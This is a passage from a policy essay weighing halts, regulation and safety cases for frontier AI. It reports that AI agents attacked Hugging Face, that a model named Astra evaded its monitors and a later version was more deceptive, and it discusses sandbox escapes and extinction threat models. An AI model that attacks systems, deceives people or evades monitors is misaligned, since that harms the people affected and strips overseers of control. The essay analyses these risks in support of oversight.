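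The proposal says the limits should evolve, so companies could keep raising them. A duty to demonstrate safeguards would still constrain companies if somebody set the threshold and the test in advance. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, notes that the proposal leaves both open. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but steady improvement in such a score can hide a cliff edge.

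Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want proof of safety to come before training. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers do not know how to give an AI the goals they intend, and that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone. Developers can practise their safety methods only on systems too weak to do this. The methods must work the first time on a system that is strong enough, because nobody would survive to correct a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call for an international halt to the development of more capable AI.

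If L is the death of all 8 billion people, even a very useful trial has to be almost perfectly safe. A trial with a 20% chance of saving 1,000 lives would be worthwhile only if p were below 1 in 40 million. No evidence about an AI model comes close to establishing a risk that low, so anyone who thinks a training run could plausibly end in extinction has good reason to oppose it.

Critics can reply that people have already survived serious failures. People stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI changed its practices afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably answer that those agents were still weak enough to stop, so surviving them is little evidence that people would survive a system too strong to stop. The two sides therefore disagree about whether some failures will be serious enough for developers to learn what they need to know but mild enough to survive, and whether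 those lessons will still apply to much stronger models.

The argument for a halt is strong on timing, since the July attack came from models OpenAI was still testing. It helps less in identifying which training run would be too dangerous. A halt would also stop some experiments that might produce better safety evidence. It would do little good if only the careful companies obeyed it, so its proponents want it to be international.

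The opposite extreme is never to require proof before deployment, on the grounds that progress is gradual and proof is unattainable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as people and organizations adapt, and they prefer building resilience to restricting who may develop powerful models. If they are right, there will be time to correct most mistakes, and demanding proof would delay useful products and concentrate power in a few companies.

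Even if adoption is slow, a model could still do harm before most people start using it. Behaviour can also change abruptly between versions. In OpenAI's test, the rate of attempted attacks fell from 56% with Sol to zero with Astra, and the next version was reportedly more deceptive. The difficulty of proof is a poor reason to drop the requirement, because developers can follow Littlewood and Strigini's advice and avoid making safety depend on near-perfect software.

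In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside AI companies, and would let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. OpenAI had said in September that it would support international approaches to deciding when development "should slow or stop".

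A law could cover training as well as release, and would reduce the pressure on each company to keep up with less careful rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the leading companies shape the rules in their own favour. The objection deserves attention because small developers would find the assessments hardest to afford. Applying the rules only above a high capability threshold would exempt most small developers.

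Ninety days without a catastrophe reveal little about the yearly risk, so the value of a waiting period depends on what evaluators test during it and what result would make them extend it. The power to block training also needs a standard. If the government must prove that a run is dangerous, the law will be much weaker than reactor licensing, which requires the operator to prove that the plant is safe.

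### Is proof possible?

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Clymer and colleagues (2024) described four arguments a developer can make: that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would not try even if it could, and that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. The evidence gets harder to collect as models improve. Testers can check directly whether a model fails at a task or escapes a sandbox, but to show that it would never try to cause a catastrophe, they need to know how it behaves in untested situations.

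In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, who helped introduce structured safety cases in other industries, doubt that current methods are good enough. A safety case has to establish how safe a system is and how confident people can be in that assessment. Engineers gain confidence in aircraft software largely by understanding how it works. They lack that understanding of trained AI models, so they rely on methods such as random testing and simulated attacks, which Bloomfield and Rushby say "deliver very low confidence". A critical system may need to be thousands of times more reliable than an everyday one, and they warn that developers can't achieve this by applying everyday methods more diligently.

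Their account of aviation suggests another weakness. They report that no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. The requirements were at fault, as when Boeing did not account for the failure of a single sensor in MCAS. An AI developer could likewise pass all its tests and still overlook a hazard, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

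Bloomfield and Rushby criticize companies for trying to fix a model's behaviour by adjusting the same model, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. They prefer separate guards that are simple enough for engineers to understand. It is easier to verify that a device cuts a sandbox's network connection than that a model will behave well. Even with such a guard, the safety case has to cover the whole system, including the people who may override the guard.

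A safety argument based on design can be stronger than one based on statistics. A power reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb because its core does not contain enough of the right material, so engineers do not have to estimate how often that would happen. Training a model on computers with no physical connection to the outside world would support a similar argument about escapes over the internet. OpenAI's offline environments are a step in this direction, but the automatic stop makes sense only because their isolation could fail. Physical isolation during training also does not show what a model will do once people use it elsewhere.

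Safety cases should include the strongest reasons to doubt them. Under the method that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, developers must refute each doubt or openly accept the remaining risk. OpenAI did well to publish the evidence that Astra could evade its monitors, because it undermined the company's own case for release. The company itself then accepted the risk. Outside examiners could have tested whether the other safeguards still worked when monitoring failed.

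Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still call the debate over safety cases for frontier AI "nascent". If proof means the kind of evidence that supports an aircraft or a reactor, nobody can provide it for the most capable models, and requiring it now would amount to a halt. If a regulator instead accepts the best evidence available, it accepts a value of p that nobody has shown to be low enough.

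### Where the switch belongs

Bloomfield and Rushby also advise people to consider how critical each decision is, meaning how much harm a mistake could do before anyone noticed and whether they could recover. This suggests that companies should require proof first at a lower capability level than they do now. A developer can reasonably learn by releasing a hosted model if it has good evidence that the model is too weak to cause an unrecoverable loss. Once it has a model at OpenAI's High level, it can no longer assume that the next one will be too weak.

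Developers should therefore prove containment before the next large training run, without waiting for a test to show that the new model is Critical. They can provide much of this evidence in advance, because containment depends partly on hardware and software that engineers can inspect. They can gather evidence about the model's own behaviour only once the model exists, but should do so before staff use it widely. OpenAI now requires Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, which is the right stage for that check.

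The limit on the probability of a catastrophe should depend on the largest loss the developer cannot rule out. For a loss of $100 billion, a well-tested set of independent barriers might one day meet a limit of 1 in 10,000. For human extinction, no combination of today's tests and monitors could meet the limit. A developer therefore has no safety argument for starting the run unless it can show that the model is too weak to cause extinction or that the model's design makes extinction impossible.
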